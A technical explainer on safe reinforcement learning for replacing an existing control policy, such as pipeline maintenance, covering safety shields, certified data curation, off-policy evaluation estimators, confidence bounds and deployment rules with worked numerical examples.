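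The original shields block every action that has any probability of leading to a bad state. If the model is right, they guarantee safety and never interfere with a policy that is already safe. But where every action carries some small risk, they block almost everything. Later shields therefore tolerate a little risk in each state, and these small risks add up. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the safest choices carry a total risk of 10%, while two riskier choices in a row raise it to 27.1%. A shield that judges each choice separately can allow both riskier choices.

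One remedy is to give the policy a risk budget for the whole run. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for systems whose probabilities are known, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) extends it to systems whose probabilities are unknown. The policy begins with the acceptable probability of a violation, say 10%. With each action, it divides that budget among the states that might follow. If two states are equally likely, they could receive 5% and 15%, because the average is still 10%. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from that state.

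Since the true probabilities are unknown, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate a range for each one and plan for the worst values in those ranges. They tested the method in two versions each of three simulated tasks, with an overall confidence of 95%. Their shields met the required safety level, whereas shields built on single best estimates often missed it when samples were few. Each check used only 15 episodes per run, which is too few to measure a small risk precisely. With very little data, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

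The method also needs samples of every action in every state. The experiments drew these from a simulator, but logs from a working plant would not contain them all. Vignola and colleagues note that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about how the system behaves, so some prior knowledge is unavoidable with any method.

### A shield learned from logged data

Galesloot and colleagues build a shield using only logged data and some knowledge of the system. The user must specify which states are unsafe, which states the policy should reach, and which transitions are possible, but doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

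1. It estimates the probability of each transition from the logs and puts a margin around it. The margin is √(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N), where N is the number of times the logs contain that action in that state, and δ_T is the permitted chance of error for that transition.
2. For each action in each state, it calculates the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It assumes the worst probabilities within the margins, and the safest possible actions afterwards.
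3. It permits the action only if the resulting probability of failure is below a threshold θ. (This θ is a probability and has nothing to do with the distance threshold for the unknown zone.)

Narrow margins of error require many trials. A system with 50 states, four actions and four possible results of each action has 800 transitions. If the total chance of error is limited to 10% and divided equally, each transition is allowed a 0.0125% chance of error. The margin is then 22 percentage points after 100 trials of an action, 7 after 1,000 and about 2 after 10,000. After 100 trials, a transition with an estimated probability of 5% could have a true probability as high as 27%.

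Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ (90% in their experiments), every action the shield permits also meets the threshold in the real system. This guarantee assumes that the safest actions follow each permitted one, and the shield does not account for risks the policy has already taken. A policy can therefore take one permitted risk after another and exceed θ over the whole run, as in Heck and colleagues' example. The proof also requires every state to have at least one action that meets the threshold. Where none did in the experiments, the shield permitted the least risky action and any others close to it.

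They combined the shield with safe policy improvement, which aims to return a policy that is at most a stated margin worse than the existing one. Such methods fall back on the existing policy where data are scarce, and normally assume that it is safe. The shield makes that assumption unnecessary because it also removes unsafe actions from the existing policy.

The four benchmarks were a set of randomly generated decision problems, a boat that should stay near the edge of a waterfall without going over, a walk across a frozen lake with holes in it, and a small Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. Galesloot and colleagues repeated the whole process 1,000 times with fresh data for each setting, and reported the average return across all runs and across the worst ten.

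With little data, the shielded methods did better than the same methods without a shield, both on average and in the worst runs. With plenty of data, the two usually performed equally well. The difference was largest in Pacman, where the worst 1% of shielded runs beat the average unshielded run at every data set size. The worst runs come from the unluckiest data sets, not the worst episodes of a single policy, so the results show protection against poor data more than against rare accidents.

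On the frozen lake, small data sets produced policies that stayed out of the holes but never reached the goal. These policies used only permitted actions but did not meet the specification, which included reaching the goal. On the random problems, the average return with little data was slightly below zero, a sign that some policies still ended up in traps.

The logs in these tests also contained far more unusual actions than a real company's logs would, because Galesloot and colleagues generated them with policies that acted at random half of the time, or 95% of the time in the waterfall task. With a real company's logs, the margins around those actions would be much wider. An engineer would also have to sort continuous measurements, such as corrosion depth, into a limited number of states before applying the method.

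### Certifying the training data

Shields and cost limits need someone to define unsafe states or costs in advance. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) requires only two kinds of human judgment. People compare pairs of short clips and say which looks safer, and they judge whether the total cost of each of 200 whole episodes went over budget. A program learns from the comparisons to score the safety of every logged episode. It then keeps the episodes with the highest scores and trains a policy to imitate them.

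The procedure uses the 200 judgements to check the selection. It first tests the top 15% of episodes, then larger selections, and stops at the first one that fails. In the main experiments, a selection was acceptable if at most 25% of its episodes were unsafe. About 30 of the 200 judged episodes would fall in the top 15%, and the test would pass only if no more than four of them were unsafe. If that first selection fails, the procedure returns a cautious selection marked as uncertified.

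The guarantee is that the procedure will certify an unacceptable selection in at most 10% of all runs, including those that end in refusal. On one task, Haroon and Fleming repeated the check thousands of times and obtained a certificate in under 1% of runs. Every one of those certificates was wrong, but the guarantee still held because they made up less than 10% of all runs. An approver should therefore ask how often the procedure would certify data like these, which Haroon and Fleming show how to estimate from the same 200 judgements.

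On 15 DSRL tasks, the resulting policies stayed within the cost budget on 12, but the procedure issued a certificate on only 4. Three methods that use a recorded cost for every step stayed within budget on 5, 4 and 2 tasks. When Haroon and Fleming retrained one of these methods on the certified selections, all 36 runs stayed within budget. Trained on the full data, it had exceeded the budget by nearly half on the two navigation tasks among the four certified ones. In all these tests the benchmark's own cost function supplied the comparisons and judgements, so nobody knows yet how well the procedure works with human judges.

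The certificate describes the training data, and a policy trained on acceptable data can still be unsafe. On a swimming-robot task, only 14.5% of the selected episodes were unsafe, well within the limit, yet the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even training sets with no unsafe episodes led to violations on 3 of 20 tasks. Imitation is never exact, and small errors can take a policy into situations that the selected episodes don't contain. The certificate is useful for rejecting bad data before training a policy, but it can't replace an evaluation of the policy.

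### Do barriers block better actions?

A fair objection to barriers is that they tie a new policy to past practice. If a company's engineers have never coated a moderately corroded pipe, the unknown zone rules out coating one, even if it would save millions. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki counts the pull of expert data towards past practice as a safety advantage, which is reasonable only to the extent that past practice was good.

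A policy can still improve a great deal within the bans. On a moderately corroded pipe, where the expert rule mostly uses inhibitor, a new policy could use pigging every time, or time its coatings better, without trying any new actions. Barriers also do not always reduce the return. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, shielded agents reached high rewards early in training because they did not have to discover every danger themselves. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues found that, with more samples, their shielded policies came close to the reward achievable with full knowledge of the system.

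In those tasks, though, the dangerous actions mostly lowered the return as well. Galesloot and colleagues accept that their shield may block a valuable action that carries a small risk. Heck and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the system to one of two places, each with a safe action and one that always ends in disaster, and the total risk may be at most 50%. A policy may then take the dangerous action in one place but not in both. A shield acts on a single run and has no record of what the policy would have done had the coin landed the other way, so it must either block some safe policies or allow some unsafe ones.

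How much this matters depends on the reason for the ban. More data can narrow the margins of a learned shield and so release actions that it blocked only because of uncertainty. The unknown zone doesn't shrink in the same way, because a policy that obeys the ban never tries the banned action. Handing over to a person doesn't solve this, because it happens only when every action is banned. The distance rule can instead come to permit too much if engineers keep adding the new policy's logs to the old ones. Each new trial can then extend the permitted region by up to θ, and after several updates the policy may be acting far from anything the original staff tried.

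The owner should decide both matters deliberately. People can try a promising banned action under supervision, on a section of pipe where failure would do little harm, and add the results to the logs. Fixing the set of reference states at approval prevents the slow drift. The approver can also run the policy in simulation with and without each barrier, and compare how much each barrier reduces the return with how many failures it prevents.

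## Estimating the new policy's performance from logged data

After setting the barriers, the approver needs to know the restricted policy's likely return. Off-policy evaluation estimates that return from the existing policy's logs.

Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, divide earlier methods into two families. Importance sampling reweights the logged returns, which gives estimates that are correct on average but can vary widely between sets of logs. Regression fits a model to the logs and calculates the return from it. These estimates vary less, but they can be biased, and the bias is hard to measure from the data. Doubly robust estimation combines the two methods.

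### Importance sampling

Importance sampling gives a logged episode more weight if the new policy is likelier than the existing one to choose the same actions. The importance weight of an episode with T steps is

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × … × [π(a_T | s_T) / π_b(a_T | s_T)]

where π is the new policy and π_b the existing one. The estimate is the average of the weighted returns over n episodes:

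V_IS = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

Here Gᵢ is the return of episode i. The probability of an episode also depends on how the system responds to each action, but that response is the same under both policies, so it cancels out. The method therefore needs no model of the system.

Suppose each episode is a single choice between actions A and B. The existing policy takes A with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.9, so an episode with A weighs 9 and an episode with B weighs 1/9. On a scale from 0 to 1, A always returns 0.8 and B always returns 0.5, which makes the new policy's true expected return 0.77. The estimate from ten logged episodes depends on how many of them happen to contain A:

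| Episodes with A | Probability | Importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 19% | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 2.20 or more | 0.79 or more |

The importance-sampling estimates are unbiased because, over many sets of logs, they average exactly 0.77, the new policy's true return. But 61% of the estimates are either far too low or higher than the maximum possible return.

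The effective sample size shows how little information such logs contain:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

With one A among the ten episodes, the effective sample size is 10² / 81.1, or about 1.2, so the ten episodes give little more information than a single episode of the new policy would.

Longer episodes make this much worse, because the weights multiply. An episode with ten A's in a row has a weight of 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion. The new policy would produce such an episode 35% of the time, and the existing policy once in ten billion episodes. Even a million logged episodes would almost certainly contain none, and the estimate would usually be far too low. On average, about 1.2 billion logged ten-step episodes would provide as much information as one episode of the new policy.

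Small differences between policies also compound. If one policy takes an action with probability 0.5 at each step and the other with 0.6, the effective sample size falls by only about a third over ten steps. Over the 360 months of a full pipeline episode, matching one episode of the new policy would take about 1.4 million logged episodes.

The formula also needs the existing policy's probabilities. If the existing policy is only the staff's habits, analysts must estimate these probabilities from the logs, and any errors in the estimates multiply along with the weights. If the staff also acted on information missing from the logs, as doctors often do, the weights can be wrong no matter how many episodes there are.

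Finally, the existing policy must sometimes take every action that the new policy might take. If it never takes one of them, the logs contain no episodes with that action to reweight. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1, so that the missing episodes count as if they had earned the lowest possible return. The estimate is then too low on average, which is safer than being too high. Mahmoodzadeh Poornaki's ban on untried actions avoids the problem when the existing policy is a written rule.

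### Reducing the variance

An action cannot affect a reward that came before it. Per-decision importance sampling therefore weights each reward only by the actions up to that point:

V_PD = average over episodes of (w₁:₁ r₁ + γ w₁:₂ r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) w₁:T r_T)

where w₁:t is the product of the first t ratios and γ is the discount factor. Take a three-step episode in which each action has a ratio of 9 and each reward is 1, with no discounting. The ordinary formula gives 729 × 3 = 2,187, while the per-decision formula gives 9 + 81 + 729 = 819. The estimate is still unbiased and usually varies less. Per-decision weighting is a sensible replacement for the ordinary form whenever rewards arrive during the episode, but it doesn't help if the only reward comes at the end. Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations*, report using it in most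 of their work on recommendation systems at Adobe.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

V_WIS = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The result always lies within the range of the logged returns, as the last column of the table shows. But the method introduces some bias, and its estimates in the example average 0.68 instead of 0.77. Analysts can also divide separately at each step, and Jiang and Li describe this version as the most practical importance-sampling method for a single best estimate.

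The direction of the bias matters to an approver because it can make a bad policy look better than it is. With a single logged episode, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that episode's return. Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) explain in *Bootstrapping with Models* that the estimate therefore starts near the existing policy's value and moves towards the new policy's as the logs grow. For example, if A returned only 0.1, the new policy's true value would be 0.14, but ten episodes without an A would still give an estimate of 0.50.

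### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation works backwards from the end of the episode. Q is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the new policy afterwards. When the states and actions are few enough to list, the method has three steps:

1. For the last step of the episode, average the logged rewards for each action in each state. These averages are the first Q values.
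2. Calculate the value of each state under the new policy, V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), where the sum runs over the actions.
3. Move back one step. For each state and action, average r + γV(s′) over the logged cases, where s′ is the state that followed. Repeat until the first step, then average V over the starting states.

The method can combine parts of different episodes. In the ten-step example, 1,000 logged episodes would contain about 100 uses of A at each step, but almost certainly no episode that uses A at all ten steps. If the state captures everything that affects what happens next, those separate uses are enough to estimate the new policy's performance.

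Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, give the variance for large samples. It depends on the sum

Σ over steps of E_b[(d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a))² × Var(r + V(s′) | s, a)]

where d_π and d_b are the frequencies with which the new and existing policies reach a state and take an action at that step, and E_b is an average over the existing policy's data. The ratios at different steps add up instead of multiplying. In the ten-step example, if the actions do not change which states come up, the variance at each step grows by a factor of about 8, and the factors never compound into billions.

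With many states, or continuous measurements such as corrosion depth, the analyst has to replace the averages with a regression. Hanna and colleagues distinguish two causes of bias in model-based estimates, and both apply here. The first is missing data. If the logs contain no example of an action in a state, the analyst has to assume something about it, and a pessimistic assumption makes it less likely that the estimate is too high. The second is a model of the wrong type. If no function of the chosen type fits the true values, the estimate is biased, and more data will not remove that bias.

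Fitted Q evaluation is suited to problems where episodes are long, the state is fully described, and the logged data include many trials of the relevant actions. Jiang and Li are wary of relying on regression alone, because each assumption made for the evaluation makes its result less credible. An approver who receives such an estimate should ask what evidence supports the model.

### Doubly robust estimation

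Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its errors. For each logged episode, Jiang and Li work backwards through

D_t = V̂(s_t) + ρ_t × (r_t + γD_{t+1} − Q̂(s_t, a_t))

Here V̂ and Q̂ are the model's estimates, ρ_t is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t, and D is zero after the last step. The estimate is the average of D₁ over the episodes.

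In the one-step example, suppose a model from separate data predicts 0.75 for A and 0.5 for B. Its estimate of the new policy's return is 0.725. An episode with A adds a correction of 9 × (0.8 − 0.75) = 0.45, and an episode with B adds nothing. Averaging over ten episodes with zero, one or two A's gives estimates of 0.73, 0.77 and 0.82, a much narrower range than importance sampling alone. With a bad model that predicts 0.2 for A, the same logs give 0.23, 0.77 and 1.31. These estimates are still unbiased, but they lose most of the gain in precision.

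For the estimate to be unbiased, the analyst must know the existing policy's probabilities and set aside some of the logs for the formula, so that it uses no episodes from which the new policy or the model was learned. The estimator is called doubly robust because, when the analyst must estimate the probabilities as well, the estimate is still correct with enough data if either the probabilities or the model has the right form.

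Even a perfect model removes only the variance from the existing policy's random choice of actions. The weights still magnify the randomness in rewards and in the system's responses. Jiang and Li also prove that, in certain cases with almost no assumptions about the system, their estimator's variance matches a theoretical minimum for unbiased estimators. Methods that do much better in such cases must rely on additional assumptions.

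Doubly robust estimation is a good choice when the existing policy is a written rule, episodes are fairly short and the analyst has a reasonable model. Hanna and colleagues also use a version with weighted importance sampling, which has a little bias but lower variance. They note that the model alone can be more accurate when the weights vary too much.

### Lower bounds that hold for any number of episodes

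An estimate of 0.77 doesn't tell the approver how low the true value might be. A lower confidence bound does, by subtracting an allowance for bad luck. The simplest bound, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

mean − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the permitted chance of error and b is the highest value that any single item in the average could take. The items must be independent and lie between 0 and b. With 100 returns between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the formula deducts 0.12. If importance weights stretch the range to 9, it deducts 1.1, which is more than any possible return. Bringing the deduction back to 0.12 would take 8,100 episodes.

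The bound by Maurer and Pontil takes the observed spread into account:

mean − √(2S² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

where S² is the sample variance. It makes the same assumptions as Hoeffding's bound, but the range b now counts for much less in large samples, because the formula divides it by about n and not by √n. With 10,000 returns between 0 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, it deducts 0.004, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding.

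The Anderson–Massart bound doesn't need to know b at all. It sorts the items from lowest (z₁) to highest (zₙ), sets z₀ to 0, and calculates

zₙ − Σ (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ) × min(1, i/n + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n))

with i running from 0 to n − 1. In effect, it treats a share of the highest items as if they had been zero. With 100 episodes and 95% confidence, that share is 13.6%. The items must be independent and come from the same distribution, which means that a single existing policy must have produced all the logs.

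The following table shows these bounds, and Student's t, for the one-step example. The logs contain A in exactly 10% of episodes, so the estimate is 0.77 in both columns.

| 95% lower bound | 100 episodes | 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.33 | 0.66 |
| Maurer–Pontil | −0.60 | 0.70 |
| Anderson–Massart | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Student's t (approximate) | 0.41 | 0.73 |

With 100 episodes, none of the first three bounds is useful. The ten episodes with A account for almost all of the estimate, and Anderson–Massart sets those ten to zero. With 10,000 episodes, all three bounds exceed the existing policy's return of 0.53.

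Thomas and colleagues devised another bound to handle the long upper tail of weighted returns. They cap every weighted return at a value c before applying a version of the Maurer–Pontil formula. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. Lowering c narrows the range of the returns but cuts off more of their actual value. They choose c using a twentieth of the data and calculate the bound on the rest, because choosing the cap on the same data would invalidate the guarantee.

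They compared the four bounds on a simplified version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley. The data were 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the theoretical maximum was more than a billion. At 95% confidence, the capped bound was 0.154, Anderson–Massart was 0.055, Maurer–Pontil was −129,703 and Hoeffding was −5,831,000. All four are valid, but the last two are useless to an approver because returns are already known to be at least zero.

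For very long episodes, bounds based on products of weights become useless. Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, instead weight each state by how often the new policy visits it relative to the existing one. If the existing policy spends 40% of its time in a state and the new one 20%, the state's weight is 0.5, however long the episode. The analyst then multiplies this weight by the usual ratio for the action taken. Because the state weights are estimates, the method considers a range of system behaviour close to what the logs show and takes the worst case as the lower bound. A wider range also allows for a change in the environment, such as when a vaccine tested on healthy young people is given to the elderly. The user has to decide how much change to allow for, because the logs don't contain that information.

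### Approximate bounds

Bounds that hold for any sample size are often too cautious to support a decision. Student's t gives a tighter one:

mean − t × S / √n

where t is about 1.66 for 100 episodes at 95% confidence. It assumes that the average would follow a bell curve if someone collected the logs many times over. This becomes reasonable with enough episodes, but a few huge weights can mean that "enough" is a very large number.

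The bootstrap makes no assumption about the shape of the curve:

1. Draw n episodes at random from the logs, returning each one before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the estimate from this new set.
3. Repeat many times and sort the results. The value with 5% of the results below it is the 95% lower bound.

The bootstrap works with any of the estimators, and a refinement called BCa corrects for skewed results. However, the bootstrap assumes that the logs represent what the system can do. Hanna and colleagues point out that it has good guarantees as the sample size approaches infinity, but none for a finite sample.

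In the small example, suppose again that A returns only 0.1, so the new policy's true value is 0.14. If ten logged episodes contain no A, no resampled set contains one either. Weighted importance sampling then gives 0.50 for every resampled set, so the "95% lower bound" is also 0.50. This happens in 35% of cases, whereas a valid 95% lower bound would exceed the true value in at most 5%.

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) measured error rates on artificial data with a long upper tail, running 100,000 trials at each of several sample sizes from 20 to 2,000. The capped bound was never wrong, which shows how cautious it is. Student's t was wrong less than 5% of the time in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. BCa stayed close to 5% throughout. However, the test data were fairly mild. They were only about half as lopsided as the weighted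 returns in the one-step example, and returns from long episodes are far more lopsided.

The same paper calls an algorithm "safe" if it uses the capped bound and "semi-safe" if it relies on a false but reasonable assumption, as it does with Student's t or BCa. An approver can usefully ask which label applies. A fair argument for the approximate bounds is that every bound computed from past data assumes a stable environment. If the system changes, even a strict bound holds only approximately, and the error from assuming a bell curve may be smaller than the error from assuming stability. Jiang and Li also note that practitioners usually find strict intervals too pessimistic and use approximations. The argument is weakest when a few episodes carry most of the weight, because the approximation is least accurate then.

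### How often do the intervals contain the true value?

In a simulator, researchers can check an interval method by generating many sets of logs and measuring how often the interval contains the true value. This frequency is the method's coverage. Width matters too, because an interval from minus to plus infinity would have perfect coverage but be useless.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested a bootstrap that generates new logs instead of resampling old ones. It estimates transition and reward probabilities from the logs, simulates new sets of logs under the existing policy, and applies fitted Q evaluation to each set. The spread of the results shows how far the original estimate might be from the truth. The logs don't have to contain complete episodes, but the states must be few enough to list. The existing policy must also have some chance of taking every action the new policy uses, in the same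 state and at the same step.

The harder of their two tests was a walk along a cliff edge on a slippery grid, with a reward of −1 for each move and −50 for a fall. The table shows their results for 95% intervals when the logs came from a different policy.

| Logged episodes | Generated logs: coverage | Average width | Resampled episodes: coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 687 | 93% | 944 |
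| 100 | 86% | 96 | 99% | 67 |
| 200 | 88% | 5.6 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 500 | 95% | 3.5 | 93% | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 2.5 | 94% | 2.5 |

Each coverage figure comes from 100 repetitions, so anything from about 91% to 99% is consistent with a true 95%. The new method's coverage was clearly below 95% with 200 episodes or fewer. At 100 episodes, its 95% intervals were wider than those from ordinary resampling and still contained the true value less often, although Wang and colleagues see narrower intervals as its advantage. The row for 200 episodes is perhaps the most worrying for an approver, because a width of 5.6 looks reasonable and the approver could not tell from the interval alone that such intervals miss the true value 12% of the time.

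The method did better on the other test, a ten-step problem with two states and two fairly similar policies. With 50 episodes, it reached 89% coverage with an average width of 2.1, while resampling episodes gave 91% and 3.0. By 1,000 episodes, both methods reached 95% with nearly equal widths. A third method, which resampled individual steps and so ignored the links between them, gave an average width of 2,370 on the cliff test with 50 episodes.

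These intervals are two-sided, and their coverage does not show which side the misses were on. Someone who plans to use only the lower end would need to know how often that end was above the true value.

### Predicting a single episode

All these bounds are on the average return. A prediction interval instead gives a range for the return of one future episode, which is what a patient would want to know. More data narrows a bound on the average towards a single number, but it cannot remove the variation between episodes.

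Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, construct such intervals by checking a model's past errors:

1. Divide the logs into two parts and use one to train a model of the returns under the new policy.
2. In the other part, take k logged rewards and add a random draw from the model to stand in for all later rewards.
3. Sample these cases according to their importance weights, so that they resemble what the new policy would do.
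4. Measure how far each result lies from the model's prediction. For a 90% interval, extend the prediction in both directions by the distance that covers about 90% of the cases.

The full method repeats the last two steps and combines the intervals. The importance weights cover only k steps, so they don't grow with the length of the episode. Increasing k makes the estimate depend less on the model but makes the weights less reliable.

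On a simple two-state problem, the 90% intervals contained 87% of returns with k = 1, 91% with k = 2 and 94% with k = 8. Their average widths were 7.6, 8.1 and 9.3, respectively. The average return in this problem is about 8, so a typical interval runs from roughly 4 to 12. Intervals taken directly from the model, without the correction, contained too few returns.

The two policies in this test were very similar, with no single-step ratio above 1.5, so the test is weak evidence about policies that differ as much as those in the one-step example. The guarantee also applies only as the amount of data grows, and any errors in the weights or the model weaken it. Gan and colleagues also used accurate returns from the simulator to choose a setting that controls how the method combines its intervals, which a practitioner with only logs could not do. With k = 2, other values of this setting gave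 coverage of 91% to 96%, so a poor choice would mainly have made the intervals wider.

A 90% prediction interval leaves out one episode in ten on average across starting states, and may leave out more for some of them. If a pipe bursts in 1% of runs, the interval can achieve its 90% coverage without including any bursts. An approver who is worried about bursts should estimate their probability directly. The same estimators can do this if each episode is scored 1 for a burst and 0 otherwise, although few logs contain enough bursts for a precise estimate.

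### Signs that an estimate has failed

An approver can ask for several checks that need only the logs and the two policies.

**Effective sample size and average weight.** A small effective sample size means that a few episodes determine the result, but a large one can be misleading. If none of the ten episodes contains A, every weight is 1/9 and the effective sample size is 10, the maximum, even though the logs have no data on the action that the new policy takes 90% of the time. The problem is visible in the average weight, which is 0.11 when it should be close to 1.

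**Largest weight.** The analyst should report the largest weight's share of the total and repeat the calculation without that episode. With one A in ten episodes, the A episode has 90% of the total weight, and removing it lowers the weighted estimate from 0.77 to 0.50. The entire case for the new policy therefore depends on one episode. The analyst should still keep that episode in the main estimate, because dropping it would introduce another bias.

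To check for missing support, meaning actions that the new policy might take but the logs lack, the analyst can list the policy's possible actions in each state and count how often they appear in the logs. Weighted importance sampling hides these gaps. If 30% of the new policy's episodes would involve an untried action, the method in effect reports the average return of the other 70%, because it divides by their weight alone. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey, calls coverage the "gatekeeper" for learning from logs. When coverage is poor, it advises practitioners to prefer interval estimates and to delay deployment until they have more data.

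**Sensitivity to the estimator.** If weighted importance sampling estimates the new policy's performance at 0.50 and fitted Q evaluation estimates it at 0.77, either the weights or the model must be failing. Agreement between estimators is weaker evidence that they are right, since fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation may share the same faulty model. The team should decide in advance which estimator it will rely on, or it will be tempted to report the highest figure.

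Fitted Q evaluation can be tested on the existing policy, because the logs record what that policy earned. If the estimate is noticeably different from the recorded figure, the model is wrong. A close match is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the new policy may depend on states and actions that the existing one rarely reaches.

When these checks fail, another formula is unlikely to help much, and it is usually better to evaluate a smaller change. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues consider mixtures that follow the new policy with a certain probability at each step and the existing policy otherwise. In the ten-step example, a mixture with 10% of the new policy takes A with probability 0.18 instead of 0.9. The effective sample size is then about half the number of logged episodes, so a few hundred episodes could support a useful estimate. The estimate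 would describe the mixture and not the full new policy, but running the mixture would produce logs with nearly twice as many examples of A.

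## Deciding whether the new policy may replace the existing one

A deployment rule turns an estimate and its lower bound into a decision. The simplest rules accept or reject the new policy as a whole. Others keep the existing policy only where data are scarce, or refer individual cases to a person.

### Choosing on one part of the data and testing on the other

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues ask the user for two numbers: the lowest acceptable expected return, and δ, the highest acceptable probability of returning a policy that earns less. The procedure then has four steps:

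1. Put a fifth of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to pick a single candidate policy.
3. Compute the candidate's lower confidence bound from the test set.
4. If the bound reaches the minimum, return the candidate. Otherwise report "no solution found", and the existing policy stays.

During the search in step 2, the program predicts the bound that each policy would get from a test set of the size used in step 3. Of the policies predicted to pass the test, it picks the one with the highest estimated return. If none is predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

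With few episodes, this search tends to find policies that do very well on the training set but fail the test. Thomas and colleagues reduce the problem by considering only mixtures of the new and existing policies, which must stay close to the existing one. On the mountain car problem, they could approve an improvement under their strictest bound with 900 episodes, and with 400 when they used mixtures.

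This rule's main advantage is that the test needs no model of the system and can be applied to a candidate policy from any learning method. However, the test relies on importance weights, so it needs impractical amounts of data when episodes are long.

### Why the test data can serve only once

A test at 95% confidence wrongly passes any given bad policy at most 5% of the time. If two bad policies are tested on the same data, the chance that at least one passes can reach 10%, so the procedure tests only one candidate.

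The same error is harder to notice when a team fails the test, retrains and tries again. An approver can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts in advance. Five attempts at 99% confidence each keep the total probability of error within 5%, provided that the team learns only whether each candidate passed. If the team sees the bounds or the test episodes, it can fit the next candidate to them, and the 5% limit no longer holds.

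The risk of a bad approval also grows with repeated approvals. Thomas and colleagues propose an incremental version, in which each approved policy gathers data for choosing the next. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad approval in k rounds at no more than 2δ. Thomas (2017) corrected this bound to kδ in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. With δ at 0.05, the correction raises the bound for ten rounds from 10% to 50%.

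This is a worst case, and in the experiments wrong approvals stayed below 0.6% on mountain car and never occurred in a small grid task or a digital marketing task. These results came from a version that reuses old test episodes alongside new ones, even though the old ones have already influenced which policies ran. Thomas and colleagues expect the resulting bias to be small, but the strict guarantee holds only until the first change of policy.

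### Bounding the difference between the policies

Thomas and colleagues set the minimum return in their experiments to an estimate of what the existing policy earns. If the existing policy actually earns 0.65 but the estimate is 0.63, a policy that earns 0.64 meets the minimum even though it is worse. If the estimate is too high, the rule can reject policies that are better than the existing one.

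It is better to bound the difference directly, meaning the new policy's return minus the existing one's. The average of wG − G over the logged episodes estimates this difference, where w is an episode's importance weight and G is its return.

Suppose each episode is one choice between action A, which always returns 0.8, and action B, which always returns 0.5. The existing policy takes A half of the time and the new one 60% of the time. With 400 logged episodes, half of them with A, Student's t gives these approximate bounds:

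| Quantity | Estimate | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| New policy's return | 0.680 | at least 0.657 |
| Existing policy's return | 0.650 | at most 0.662 |
| Difference | 0.030 | at least 0.019 |

The separate bounds overlap, so only the bound on the difference can show that the new policy is better. Much of the random variation in the logs affects both estimates in the same way. For example, logs that happen to contain many A's raise both estimates. The more similar the policies are, the more of this shared variation cancels out when the estimates are subtracted.

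*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016) applies the same idea to models of the system. It compares each candidate policy with the existing one within every model consistent with the data, and looks for the candidate whose smallest advantage is largest. For example, suppose the existing policy would earn 100 in a mild climate and 60 in a harsh one, while the new policy would earn 104 and 63. Comparing the new policy's worst case (63) with the existing policy's best case (100) would lead to a rejection, although the new policy is better in both climates.

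The existing policy is always an option in this search, with an advantage of exactly zero, so the result can't be worse than the existing policy as long as the real system is among the models considered. The exact calculation is tractable only for small problems.

### Several requirements at once

Seldonian algorithms extend the split-and-test procedure to any harm that the user can score. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas and colleagues allow several limits, each with its own permitted probability of error. In the insulin simulation, each episode was one day, and the algorithm could find safe improvements with one to five months of data. The supplement calls this algorithm "quasi-Seldonian", meaning that its guarantee is only approximate, as with "semi-safe" in the 2015 paper.

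Adding limits does not raise the risk of a wrong approval, as adding candidates does. A policy that breaks one of ten limits is approved only if it passes the test for that limit, which happens at most 5% of the time. The approver can be less confident that all ten bounds are correct, but a wrong approval is no more likely. Adding limits does make good policies fail more often. If a good policy has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it passes all five only 59% of the time.

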